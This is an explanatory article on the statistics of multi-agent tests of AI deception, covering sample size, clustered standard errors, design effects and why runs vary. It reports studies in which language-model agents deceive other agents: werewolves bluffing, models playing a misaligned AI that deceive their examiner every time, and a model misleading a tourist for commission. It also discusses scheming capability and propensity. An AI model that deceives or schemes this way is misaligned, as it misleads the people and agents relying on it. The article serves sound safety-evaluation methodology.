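# Sample size and variance in multi-agent tests of AI deception and scheming

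## Deception tests in multi-agent games and the statistics they need

In multi-agent tests of AI deception, several language-model agents interact, usually by playing a game, while researchers measure how often the agents mislead one another and how well the deception works. A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a text description of the situation and carries out the action the model writes back. Many of the games are social deduction games, in which a few players have a secret role they want to hide and the others try to find them by talking and voting. A common choice is Mafia, also called Werewolf, which Dimitry Davidoff developed in 1986, according to *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026).

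Chance plays a large part in these games. Software assigns the roles at random, the models choose their words partly at random, and one odd remark on the first day can change the rest of the game. Results from a handful of games may therefore not predict well how the same agents would behave in the next handful. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how far the results might differ.

### One game of Werewolf

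Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf. Three players are werewolves and know one another. The other six form the good side: a seer, who secretly checks one player each night; a witch, who sees whom the werewolves have chosen to kill and may save that player or poison someone; a hunter, who in some circumstances may shoot another player when dying; and three villagers with no special power. Nights alternate with days, when the survivors speak in turn and vote on whom to exile. The good side wins when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when they equal the good side in number.

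In an invented example game, players 2, 5 and 8 are the werewolves, player 3 is the seer, player 6 the witch and player 9 the hunter. On the first night the werewolves kill player 4, a villager, and the witch does nothing. The seer checks player 5, finds a werewolf, and tells everyone in the morning. Player 5 replies that player 3 is lying, claims to be the real seer, and says that last night's check showed player 3 to be a werewolf. Two villagers, players 1 and 7, believe player 5. They and the three werewolves cast five of the eight votes, and their votes exile the real seer. On the second night the werewolves kill player 1. This leaves three werewolves and three other players, so the werewolves win.

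Werewolf rules vary between studies, so win rates from different versions are not comparable. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mostly used a guard where Gao and colleagues have a hunter. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed twelve-player games in which the werewolves win by killing either all the ordinary villagers or all the special roles.

An episode, or game, is one complete play, from dealing the roles to the end. The winner is the easiest thing to record. The votes add some detail. In the invented game, for example, two villagers voted against their own seer. Gao and colleagues also logged speeches, night actions and private observations, and one set of 200 games produced 11,724 decisions, about 59 per game. In many set-ups, the model also writes out its reasoning in a note that the other players cannot see. In an example from *WOLF*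 (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a werewolf privately notes that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, then says in public that Raj's hesitation looks suspicious. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how an accusation shifts listeners' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused.

Marking statements as true or false is difficult, and a false statement is not always a lie. Player 5 claims to be the seer, and the list of roles proves the claim false. Player 7, a villager, may repeat the equally false claim that player 3 is a werewolf, but believe it. Player 2, a werewolf, may truthfully remark that the village lost someone in the night. Cui and colleagues studied 5,404 public statements from 150 games but did not check whether any were true, so they describe their findings as features of werewolf speech and not of lying. In the study by Agarwal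 and colleagues, the speaker privately labels each statement as honest or as one of four kinds of deception (omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication), and the other players record how suspicious they find it. Both kinds of label contain errors that playing more games does not remove.

### Games that require lying and games that allow it

Games such as Werewolf appeal to researchers because the log records every role and private observation, so they can check what information a model had when it said something false. Outside a game, this is often unclear. The rules also give players a motive to mislead, and the game tests the detection of deception too, since villagers have to spot the liar. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe an eight-player Werewolf competition between AI models and call the game a secure sandbox for safety research. Kelly (2026)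 writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind is interested for the same reason, since researchers can probe a model's capacity for deception without real-world stakes.

Werewolf, however, nearly requires lying, because a werewolf that admits its role will probably lose. The instructions often call for deception too. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, prompt werewolves to conceal their identities and mislead the other players. A lie under those instructions shows that the model can play the role, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do without being assigned that role.

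Other games let agents choose whether to lie. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, into a game of industry, armies and a shared natural resource. Agents may announce whom they will attack next turn, and the researchers compare the announcement with the attack. Some announcements were false even when the prompt gave no permission to lie. Deception became more frequent with explicit permission, mainly through bluffing and diversion. The false announcements made without permission are closer to evidence of an inclination to lie than any result from Werewolf, because the agents were neither assigned a deceptive role nor told to lie. However, the measure counts every mismatch as a false declaration, including cases where an agent meant what it announced and then changed its mind.

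*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) includes a game called *Peer Evaluation*, in which one model plays a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and another model examines it. The first model can confess or deceive. All four models tested in that role deceived every time, even without an instruction to do so. But the experiment gave them both a misaligned character and a table of payoffs, so it is hard to tell how much of the 100% deception rate came from the models themselves and how much from the role and payoffs.

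### Four claims that need different evidence

An experiment of this kind can support several claims about the focal agent, the one whose deception is under study:

- It can deceive. This is a capability claim: the model can do something under some conditions. One well-documented episode may be enough. If player 5 plans the false seer claim in its private notes and then carries it off, the model is able to bluff.
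- It deceives at a given rate. This is a propensity claim, about how often a model does something under stated conditions. It needs a count of opportunities as well as a count of deceptions, and a unit. Player 5 deceived in 100% of its episodes so far (one out of one), but perhaps in only a third of its statements.
- It deceives more than another model. Here there are two rates, each with its own uncertainty, and the comparison is fair only if both models faced the same rules, prompts and partners. Partners are the other agents in the episode, allies and opponents alike.
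- It does not deceive. A run of honest games fits a rate of zero, but it also fits a low rate that has not shown itself yet. It also says nothing about conditions that nobody tried.

The number of episodes needed and the care needed in reading a published figure both differ greatly from one claim to the next. Agarwal and colleagues report in their abstract that 31% of werewolf turns were deceptive, based on 7,320 statements in 100 games. In their results section, they report only 324 statements, of which the speakers (villagers included) labelled 69.4% deceptive. They also report 32.4 statements per game, at which rate 324 statements would come from ten games. The study still supports the capability claim, because it shows that models produce statements they themselves label deceptive, but it can't be used to estimate a rate until someone reconciles the numbers.

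*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, grants that the capability to scheme creates a risk on its own, but considers it a different order of risk from a propensity to scheme, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Some people argue that this distinction hardly matters, because a model that can scheme is already dangerous. The paper's reasoning seems right, but it is less reassuring when the person giving the instructions wants the model to deceive.

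### Winning, deceiving and scheming

Win rates are the most common result from these games, but they are a poor measure of deception. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to kill the crew of a spaceship before the crew finish their tasks or vote the impostors out. Every player ran on Llama 3.2. An AI classifier labeled 91.2% of the impostors' deceptive remarks as equivocation (vague or evasive talk) and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. The number of impostors strongly predicted who won, but neither the amount nor the type of deception did. This may not hold for models that are better at lying, since the study tested only one model, but it shows that a side can win often without its lies being the cause.

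In an even clearer case, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in self-play and changed only the rules. The villagers won 73.4% of 500 games under the standard rules, but 56.7% of another 500 after changes to the speaking and voting order, the rules on ties, and whom the doctor may protect. The werewolves' share of wins therefore rose from about 27% to 43% with no change of model. Team play makes wins even harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues point out that a team's victory does not show that each member played well, and Gao and colleagues note that a poor decision can still win if the opponents make mistakes.

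Deception inside a game also differs from scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what developers or users want. A model playing a werewolf that lies to the villagers is doing what its developers asked, and they can read its notes. Pham uses "scheming" more broadly, to mean one agent working against another. In Pham's restaurant game, a consultant called Maya advises a tourist who wants authentic food, but earns a 20% commission if the tourist goes to the commercialised place instead. In some trials the prompt told the model playing Maya to scheme, so a model that succeeded was following instructions. In others it did not, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still chose to mislead the tourist in 85% of trials in one condition, where the tourist trusted Maya fully and both could see their past consultations. This shows a model misleading another agent for its character's profit,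 but does not show it working against the people who built or deployed it.

Such games can contribute to the study of scheming mostly by providing evidence of capability. A model that keeps a false story consistent through several rounds of questioning has a skill that a scheming model would need.

### Estimate, standard error, confidence interval and power

In one of Gao and colleagues' configurations, the good side won 30 of 100 games. A configuration is everything that stays fixed between episodes: models, prompts, rules, settings and agent software. The 30% is an estimate, from a sample of 100 games, of the share the good side would win if the same configuration ran indefinitely.

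The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited episodes would give. For a share *p* observed in *n* independent episodes, it is

√( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.30 × 0.70 / 100 ) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. Because *n* sits under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many games. The same arithmetic applies to a deception rate, if that means the share of episodes in which the focal agent deceived at least once. It does not apply directly to a share of statements, because statements from the same game are not independent.

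A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that is 9 points each way, so the interval runs from roughly 21% to 39%. The 95% means that if many teams repeated the study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. That value is specific to the configuration tested and may differ for another model or prompt.

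With fewer games, the interval is too wide to be very useful. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a third faction, the Jester, and has ten games per condition. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, the Jester won three of ten games before the agents learned from their own play and seven of ten afterwards. Despite this large apparent change, the two results have overlapping Wilson intervals, which are more reliable in small samples than those from the simple formula. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three wins and from about 40% to 89% for seven. The study therefore bases its claims on patterns that recur across conditions, not on any single condition.

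Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Gao and colleagues gave their agents a running estimate of who the werewolves were, and tested whether urging them more strongly to follow it would help. The good side won 33 of 80 games with the milder prompt (41.2%) and 29 of 80 with the stronger one (36.2%). If the two sets of games are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7.7 points, and the 95% interval for the effect of the stronger prompt runs from 20 points worse to 10 points better. If the true gap were 5 points, a study of this size would have only about a 10% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero, so it would probably fail to detect a difference whether the prompt had an effect of that size or none.

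The same team's main comparison had much more statistical power. The good side won 39.0% of 200 games with the running estimate and 20.5% of 200 games without it. If the true gap is 18.5 points, the same rough calculation gives a power of about 98%.

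## Why statements from one game are not separate observations

The simple formula for the standard error assumes that observations are independent, meaning that knowing one does not help to predict another. Statements from the same game of Werewolf are not independent. Suppose the seer exposes a werewolf on the first morning. The werewolf spends the rest of the day denying it, and nearly everything it says counts as deceptive. In another game, nobody suspects the werewolf, so it can mostly agree with the others and rarely needs to lie. In either game, someone who has read three of the werewolf's statements can make a good guess about whether the fourth is deceptive.

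Statements from one game share the same role assignments, history of play and players. Observations that share causes in this way form a cluster. Reading more statements from a game helps a researcher describe that game more precisely, but does little to help predict the next one. Counting such observations as separate is a mistake that ecologists call pseudoreplication.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how strongly statements cluster by game. It is the share of the total variance that lies between games rather than within them. At ρ = 0, statements from the same game are no more alike than statements from different games. At ρ = 1, the statements in each game are either all deceptive or all honest, so reading more than one adds no information.

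The cost of clustering follows from a short calculation. Take *k* games with *m* statements each, and score a statement 1 if it is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. Each score has variance σ². Two scores from the same game have covariance ρσ², and two from different games have covariance zero. The variance of one game's total score is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

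Adding up *k* games and dividing by (*km*)² gives the variance of the overall deception rate:

(σ² / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The part before the square brackets is the variance that *km* independent statements would give. The part inside them is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Confidence intervals widen by a factor of its square root, so a design effect of 4 doubles their width. The effective sample size is the number of statements divided by the design effect, and it equals the number of independent statements that would carry the same information.

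WOLF, the Werewolf benchmark of Agarwal and colleagues, is a useful example because it treats each statement as a separate unit of analysis. If we take its size as about 7,200 statements from 100 games, *m* is 72. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 71 × 0.1 = 8.1, and the effective sample size would be about 890. The table shows the results for other values of ρ, with the margin of error for a rate near 50%.

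| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of statements | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 7,200 | ±1.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 4,210 | ±1.5 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 1,580 | ±2.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 890 | ±3.3 |
| 0.2 | 15.2 | 470 | ±4.5 |
| 0.5 | 36.5 | 200 | ±7.0 |
| 1 | 72.0 | 100 | ±9.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak for anyone to notice in the transcripts, costs about two-fifths of the sample.

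Longer games help very little because the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of *k*/ρ as *m* grows. For 100 games at ρ = 0.1, that ceiling is 1,000. Doubling the statements per game would raise the effective sample size from 890 to only about 940, whereas doubling the number of games would raise it to about 1,780. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for a single cluster of human ratings, where no number of ratings can give an effective sample size of 1/ρ or more.

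Real games also differ in length. Using the average number of statements for *m* is a reasonable approximation, but it makes the design effect slightly too small. Agarwal and colleagues report an average of 32 statements per game, with a spread of about 12. If games averaging 72 statements had the same relative spread, a standard refinement of the formula would raise the design effect at ρ = 0.1 from 8.1 to about 9.1.

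### Estimating the correlation

The value 0.1 is only an illustration. Researchers have to estimate ρ from their own data, and the WOLF paper does not report it. A common method compares two quantities. *W* is the average variance of the scores within a game, and *B* is *m* times the variance of the game averages. The estimate is

ρ = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*).

Suppose four invented games have ten statements each, and the numbers of deceptive statements are 1, 2, 5 and 8. The between-game mean square *B* is 1.0 and the within-game mean square *W* is about 0.18, so the intraclass correlation ρ is about 0.31. With only four games, this is a very rough estimate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a different grouping, separating real differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. An intraclass correlation is therefore hard to interpret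 without knowing what the groups are.

Published values of the correlation within a group vary widely. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) is the closest to a multi-agent game among the studies that measured it. Groups of eight copies of a model discussed a budget for 30 rounds, and the researchers then measured how far each copy's answers to a personality questionnaire had moved. In the groups that talked, the correlation was −0.079 in one scenario and 0.034 in the other, so counting the agents separately would have done little harm. The study's largest value, 0.129, came from groups that had never talked. It gave a design effect of 1.9, which reduced 40 agents to an effective sample size of 21, but it rests on only five groups.

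Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population should count as one replicate. This is the safer rule because agents that talk can influence one another, but the correlations in their study give it only weak support. They showed that talking shifted the average questionnaire answers, but not that agents in the same group became more alike. A negative correlation means that members of a group differ more than expected by chance. Werewolf games could also produce negative correlations, because every game has the same mix of werewolves and villagers.

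Correlations can be much higher when one model answers closely related questions. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which reduced the 2,400 answers to an effective 407. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, about 45 questions came from each rule. The correlation was around 0.9, and accounting for it raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *GYROval* (2026) ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's word choice. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, close to the worst case of √30, in which all 30 runs of a scenario give the same result.

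Conversations give some idea of what to expect in deception games, although none of these values comes from one. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations between people and chatbots, in which an AI judge had labelled each chatbot turn as manipulative or not. About 40% of the variation in that label was between conversations. Of 65 associations that looked significant when every turn counted separately, 30 were no longer significant when each conversation was treated as one unit. Some of the 30 may still be real, because the stricter test also has less power.

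Schessl found that the same change removed between none and about 5% of the significant results on three public collections of dialogue. On a collection of counselling sessions, it made the typical interval 1.7 times as wide, equivalent to a design effect of about 3. Because the effect varies this much between collections, borrowing a value of ρ from another study is risky.

### Miller's clustered standard error

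Researchers can also skip ρ and compute a standard error that allows for clustering directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. Miller was writing about exam-style questions that come in groups, such as several questions on one passage, but the formula works equally well for statements in a game:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (*s*_ic − *s̄*)(*s*_jc − *s̄*) ).

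SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* the total number of statements, *s*_ic the score of statement *i* in game *c*, and *s̄* the average of all scores. The triple sum runs over every pair of different statements within the same game. If both scores in a pair are above average or both are below, the product of their differences from *s̄* is positive and increases the standard error. If pairs agree no more often than chance, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. The formula does not require games of equal length or a single value of ρ.

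In the four invented games, 16 of 40 statements (40%) are deceptive. The ordinary standard error of this rate is about 8 points, and the clustered one is about 14. Calculating the deception rate in each game and treating the four rates as four observations gives a similar standard error, 16 points. The small gap between this method and clustering closes as the number of games grows.

Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On RACE-H, a set of school reading tests, the clustered standard error was only 1.10 times as large as the unclustered one. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 3.05. That corresponds to a design effect of about 9, so the DROP questions provided as much information as roughly 1,000 independent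 ones.

Evaluation software now includes the method. The UK AI Security Institute documents it for Inspect, its evaluation framework, in *Scoring Metrics*. The user names the variable that defines the clusters, which for a game would be the game's identifier. Inspect's default confidence interval also adjusts for a small number of clusters by using a *t* distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus one. For the four invented games, this widens the margin of error from 27 points to 44.

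For yes-or-no scores, Inspect offers a convenient but approximate Wilson interval based on an effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula as a first-order heuristic. It presents a beta-binomial model, which lets the underlying rate differ between clusters, as the better option.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results. Its function for clustered data resamples whole clusters, which in this case would be whole games. The library's Wilson intervals still assume independent scores, so users have to know that their data are clustered and choose the right function. To demonstrate the library, Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not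 statistically significant. Only overall scores were public, so the reanalysis had to assume independent questions and does not demonstrate the clustered function.

### What WOLF and the Among Us study count

Each WOLF game has four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. Players bid for the chance to speak. Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and villagers 10, while 20 ended without a declared winner. When players flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also labeled it deceptive about 72% of the time, but players missed about half of the deceptive statements.

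Agarwal and colleagues say they compute standard errors across the 100 games, which is the right unit of analysis. By the last round, average suspicion was 62.0% towards werewolves (standard error 1.2 points) and 45.0% towards villagers (0.9 points), a 17-point gap that is far too large to be due to chance.

The paper gives no interval for its headline figure, that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns. An interval should not be based on all 7,200 statements, because most of them come from other players. By the paper's breakdown, werewolves made 23% of the statements, which would be about 1,640, or 16 per game. At ρ = 0.1 the design effect is then only 2.5, and the margin of error is 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 if the statements were independent. The true correlation could well be higher, since the two werewolves coordinate at night and may settle on a shared story. At ρ = 0.5 the margin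 would be 6.6 points.

The paper gives two conflicting statement counts, 7,320 and 324, and this conflict matters more than the choice of ρ. In the breakdown by role, which covers only 324 statements, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive, a share outside any reasonable interval around 31%. The number of peer judgements also suggests that the smaller count is correct. Every other player judged each statement, so 7,320 statements should have produced tens of thousands of judgements, but the paper's accuracy table contains 1,711, or about five for each of 324 statements. If those 324 statements came from ten games, they would provide about as much information as 78 independent statements at ρ = 0.1.

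The peer judgements are not independent either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Players in WOLF have different roles and private information, so their judgements may be less correlated, but seven judgements still carry much less information than seven independent ones.

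Milkowski and Weninger's study of *Among Us* uses two units of analysis, the game and the utterance. It covers 1,100 games, 100 in each of 11 configurations, and the meetings in those games produced 34,882 valid utterances, about 32 per game. Results about winning use the game as the unit, so the finding that deception did not predict victory does not depend on an inflated sample size.

For results about how agents talk, the unit of analysis is the utterance. Statements of fact, such as denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what the crew said. The chi-squared statistic for the difference in speech between the roles was 103.85, compared with the 7.81 needed for significance at the 5% level. Dividing the statistic by the design effect gives a rough correction, and the difference would remain significant with any design effect up to 13. A similar test on speech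 just before an ejection gave 8.73, which a design effect of 1.12 would make non-significant.

This correction can be too large when the comparison is made within each game. Impostors and crew appear in every game, so anything that affects a whole game affects both sides and partly cancels out. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparing several models on the same prompts, where clustering by prompt makes the comparison more precise. But this does not remove the similarity between one player's utterances. In a game with a single impostor, every impostor statement comes from one agent defending one story. Analyzing the difference between the two sides in each game would deal with both problems.

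### When games form clusters too

The sample size is the number of games when each game gives one result, such as who won or whether the focal agent lied at all, and the games share only the configuration under test. It is also the number of games when comparing two prompts if each game uses only one of them, no matter how many statements the games contain.

It can be hard to tell what counts as one game. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), pairs of agents play ten rounds against each other, and each agent's record is a separate entry in the data. Both entries come from the same ten rounds, so the study resamples whole pairs. *MafiaScope* (2026) checks how consistently agents name their top suspect in Mafia. It asks for five answers at each of nine moments and compares every pair of answers from the same moment, for 90 comparisons in total. The nine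 moments come from only five games, so the 90 comparisons come from at most five independent units.

Whole games can also be related if they start from the same scenario or random seed, include the same partner models, or involve agents that carry notes from one game to the next. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs of an opinion simulation, all built from three seeds. Runs with the same seed share populations and networks, so the paper does not treat its experimental conditions as independent replications and says its tests do not show generalization.

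If a study makes a claim only about the five scenarios it used, new games within those scenarios can count as separate observations. If it makes a claim about scenarios in general, the design effect applies again, with games in place of statements and scenarios in place of games. Suppose 100 games come from five scenarios, 20 from each, and the intraclass correlation between games in the same scenario is 0.1. The design effect is then 2.9, and the 100 games give about as much information as 34 independent ones. With five games from each of 20 scenarios, the figure would be about 71. The same reasoning applies to partners, and to models when the claim is about language models in general.

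*Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception by agents that can see and move around, withdrew a finding after mixing up these levels. It had reported correlations for camouflage, a form of non-verbal deception, of −0.48 in one set of games and +0.54 in another. The negative figure came from an analysis within games, while the positive one came from comparing just six models. Using the same per-game measure for both sets, which had 192 and 576 games, gave correlations of −0.015 and +0.148, and the apparent reversal disappeared.

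## Why the same agents give different results on different runs

Two games of Werewolf with the same models, prompts and rules can end differently. Roles are dealt at random, the models choose their words partly at random, and the computers that run the models add further variation. Researchers who use a model hosted on its provider's servers can control little of the variation that comes from the computers.

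### What a seed fixes

A random seed usually sets which agent gets which role, but it can also set much else. In the opinion simulations of *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, a single seed set each agent's disposition and first stance, the order of the agents, the layout of some of the networks that linked them, and the random numbers used to choose their words. Two runs with different seeds differ in all of these at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference changed the result.

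Separate seeds for the environment and the agents let a test vary one while holding the other fixed. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, has one seed for the world and another for the agent. Its main comparison uses five agent seeds in the same world, so the results vary only because of the agents, but those results describe only that world. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), whose tests include Werewolf, instead redraws the structure of the game with each of its five seeds. Its results cover more situations, but they mix variation between games with variation in how the agents play.

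Seeds can also have unintended effects. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested seven agents on 400 security cases and found that one seed changed the order in which an agent saw its tools. With the same seed and a deterministic server, every result repeated exactly. A new seed changed up to 17% of an agent's individual results, but the agent's overall score moved by at most 5 points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Getting the same result twice with one seed is therefore not evidence that another seed would produce the same result.

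### Word choice and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the process step by step. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. For a token *i* with score *z*_i, the probability is

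*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*_i / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

Suppose an accused werewolf has just written "I am", and only two tokens are plausible. The token "the" has a score of 2.0 and leads to the false claim "I am the seer", while "not" has a score of 1.5 and leads to a simple denial. At temperature 1, the werewolf claims to be the seer in 62% of runs. At temperature 0.5, it does so in 73%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the werewolf makes the claim every time.

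Lowering the temperature changes how agents behave, as well as reducing random variation between runs. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows this in games where two agents have to make either the same choice or different ones. At the lowest temperatures, agents made the same choice as copies of themselves more often, which helped when they had to match and hurt when they had to differ. A deception rate measured at temperature 0 may likewise be a poor guide to the same model's rate at its usual temperature.

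A rerun will produce the same text if a seed fixes the random draws and the model, prompt and arithmetic are identical. Hosted models rarely meet all these conditions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the providers of the two main AI judges accepted seeds, but the judges' output still was not reproducible token by token.

### Why results vary at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, the same prompt often produces different text on shared servers because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

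Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers, which changes the rounding. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with showing in September 2025 that this is the main reason for differences between runs at temperature 0. What an agent says can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Different graphics chips, drivers and software libraries can also change the rounding, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

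Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature 0 they matter only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. At higher temperatures they slightly shift the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts on several kinds of chip and found them significant for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, but negligible near 0 or 1.

Engineers can now remove this source of variation by making the model add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, or by checking the output and redoing only the parts that need it. Both methods slow the model somewhat. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can also process one request at a time, which *Social Networks of LLM Agents* describes as necessary for exact repeats on its system. Users of a hosted model have to accept what the provider offers.

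Even with perfect arithmetic, games at temperature 0 could differ because they may start differently. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), conversations between models differed from run to run at temperature 0, and for two of the models they differed more than at some higher temperatures. The study attributes this variation to differences in the runs' starting conditions, which the conversations then preserved or amplified.

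### Tools, server load and model updates

Agents that search the web or call other programs depend on what those tools return. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a random seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. Timeouts are more likely when servers are busy. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave question-answering agents 120 seconds per question and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow server could lower an agent's measured accuracy.

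Most deception games need every player to reply, and a failed reply can favour one side. Gao and colleagues note that a witch whose reply fails may skip her action, whereas the other werewolves can make up for one werewolf's failure to choose a victim. No replies failed in their own games, even under heavy load, but with a less reliable provider such failures could be mistaken for a difference in strategy.

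Providers can also update a model without changing its name. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version among what a seed cannot control on a hosted service, but they do not measure its effect. Unlike random noise, an update can shift the average. If a team tests one prompt before an unnoticed update and another after it, the comparison mixes the effects of the prompt and the update, and playing more games with the second prompt will not separate them. Recording model versions and dates helps, as does alternating between the two prompts throughout the study.

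### How one changed token alters the rest of a run

A model's probabilities for the next token depend on everything it has written so far. Once two runs differ by one token, these probabilities differ at every later step. In a game, the other players read the changed sentence as well.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from programming. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B tried to add the same feature to Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "search" and the other with "check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it looked through a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

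Runs usually diverge early. With the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. With Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1 and token 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the typical split, but even these later differences fell within about the first 1% of the run.

Not every changed token affects the outcome. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied a committee of five agents that spent 20 rounds choosing between three health-financing policies. They ran a small open model so that each run could be replayed exactly, then slightly disturbed its internal calculations at a single token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of the 5,120 trials where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials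 where one token was well ahead.

The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording of all 15 discussions continued to differ from the original, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision differed in three. The 16 undisturbed replays matched the original exactly. These results show that changing one token can change the final decision, but three out of 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers selected the cases.

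### Ten runs of the same coding test

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest of these measurements, using single agents that fix software. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real problem reports, with automated tests that check each solution. They ran all 12 combinations of three models, two kinds of agent software and two temperatures ten times on each task, producing 60,000 trajectories, or complete attempts at a task.

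A run's score is the share of the 500 tasks that the agent solved. Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym software scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its usual temperature. A team that ran it only once could have reported any score in that range. According to the study, a gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs may therefore be noise.

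The table shows the standard deviation of the ten scores, in percentage points.

| Model and agent software | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

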